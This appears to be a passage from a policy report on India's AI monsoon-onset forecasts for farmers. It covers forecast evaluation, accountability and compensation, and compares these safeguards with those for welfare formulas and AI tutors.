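Farmers who depend on rain have to guess when the monsoon has really begun. If they sow after an early shower and two dry weeks follow, the seedlings may die. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent weekly forecasts to 38 million farmers in 13 states, giving the chance that lasting rains would start in each of the next four weeks. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* how they blended two AI weather models with a statistical model based on 124 years of rain-gauge records.

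Every host could copy the team's test for deciding whether to send a forecast, which was whether it was better than what farmers already knew. Around one latitude, the historical calendar gave a 9% chance that the rains would start in the week after 26 June. But a farmer who has seen no rain by then can rule out the earlier dates, which raises the chance to 42%. The plain calendar is therefore too easy to beat. At longer lead times, the AI models alone did not reliably beat the corrected calendar, so the team used the blend, which did.

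The blend also did well in 2025, when the monsoon reached the mainland eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks. But in seven of the 28 forecast areas, the rains began before the first message went out. Aitken and colleagues reasonably left these areas out of their accuracy figures, since the model had made no error, but the service still failed the farmers there.

A single season can't show whether a forecast was wrong. If it gives a 70% chance that the rains will start in a given week and they don't, it may still have been a good forecast. Researchers can check by collecting all the weeks with a 70% forecast and seeing whether the rains started in about 70% of them. Neighbouring areas share the same weather, so this takes many years of data, which researchers can get by running the models on past seasons. *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon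 onset prediction* (Gupta, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) found that models predicting false starts to the monsoon were consistently overconfident when they gave high probabilities. Yields are a poor measure of a forecast because pests, prices and later rain also affect them, and a cautious farmer may sensibly accept a smaller harvest to reduce risk.

Aitken and colleagues therefore propose measuring whether farmers change their plans. According to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing*, 31% to 52% of farmers did so after receiving the 2025 forecasts. This measure works only if the forecast is accurate and farmers understand it, since a convincing but wrong message would change their plans too. If those shares held for all 38 million recipients, one bad forecast could mislead 12 to 20 million farmers in the same week, whereas errors in a clinic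 tool usually harm people one at a time.

The India Meteorological Department, the national weather service, adopted the idea in May 2026. *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports weekly forecasts for 3,196 blocks, which are subdivisions of districts. The department's separate forecast for the state of Kerala missed the monsoon's arrival by nine days, according to *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026). The Wire's *Kharif sowing down 23%, govt urges farmers to delay planting* reports that in June, with rainfall more than 40% below normal, governments told farmers to wait until 75–100 mm had fallen before sowing. Farmers can follow that rule with a simple rain gauge, so it would also serve as a fallback when the messages stop.

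The farmer bears the loss from a bad forecast. India's public crop insurance covers only farmers who enrol, at a premium of up to 2% of the insured sum for summer food crops. India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare (2025), in *Dependancy of Cultivable Land on Monsoon*, blames some late or short payments on state governments' delays, banks' mistakes and disputes over yields. Claims depend largely on an area's average yield, so the scheme may compensate farmers when a bad forecast leads to losses across the area. It gives little protection to a farmer who loses a single field after following a chatbot's bad advice about pests.

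### Which steps carry over

In the table, "same" means that a host can follow the step as described for clinics.

| Step | Welfare formula | AI tutor | Rain forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to accept | Same, with payment by area as the simpler remedy | Same, with extra lessons as the simpler remedy | Same, with farmers' own knowledge as the simpler remedy |
| Write the agreement | Same, plus the right to publish the formula | Same, plus limits on the use of children's conversations | Same |
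| Test locally | Substitute: a new household survey | Substitute: teachers mark the replies | Substitute: rain records from past seasons |
| Introduce in stages | Same, with lots deciding which areas start first | Same, by school | Substitute: silent running on past seasons |
| Rely on a trained person to catch errors | Fails | Same, if a teacher is present | Fails |
| Monitor | Substitute: visits to people the formula rejected | Substitute: exams without the tool | Substitute: rain gauges |
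| Fall back | Substitute: pay everyone in the poorest areas | Same, with textbooks | Substitute: a rainfall rule |
| Compensate for harm | Substitute: appeals to a person, with back payment | Fails | Fails, except where insurance pays |

The visits need not take much staff time. Suppose a programme rejects 10,000 households and staff visit 300 of them, chosen at random. If 60 are poor enough to qualify, the formula has wrongly rejected about 2,000 households, or 20% of those it turned down, give or take five percentage points. At an hour a visit, one person could finish the work in less than two months. Relying on appeals would reveal only the households that knew how to complain.

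An appeal should go to someone who can overrule the software, and the household should keep its benefit, or pay only the minimum premium, until that person decides. Some people will appeal just to delay a correct decision. A 30-day deadline for deciding appeals limits the cost of these delays and gives the office a reason to hire enough staff.

A donor could test compensation for farmers who rely on forecasts, with no proof of fault required. The donor would pay for new seed whenever the forecast gave at least a 70% chance of lasting rains and they didn't come. If the forecasts are accurate, this should happen after no more than about three in ten such messages. With 5,000 farmers and an assumed $20 of seed each, the expected cost would then be at most $30,000 per message, but it would be higher if the forecaster were overconfident. Paying 38 million farmers this way would be far too expensive,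 but a small trial would show whether farmers use the forecasts more when they know they can replace their seed.
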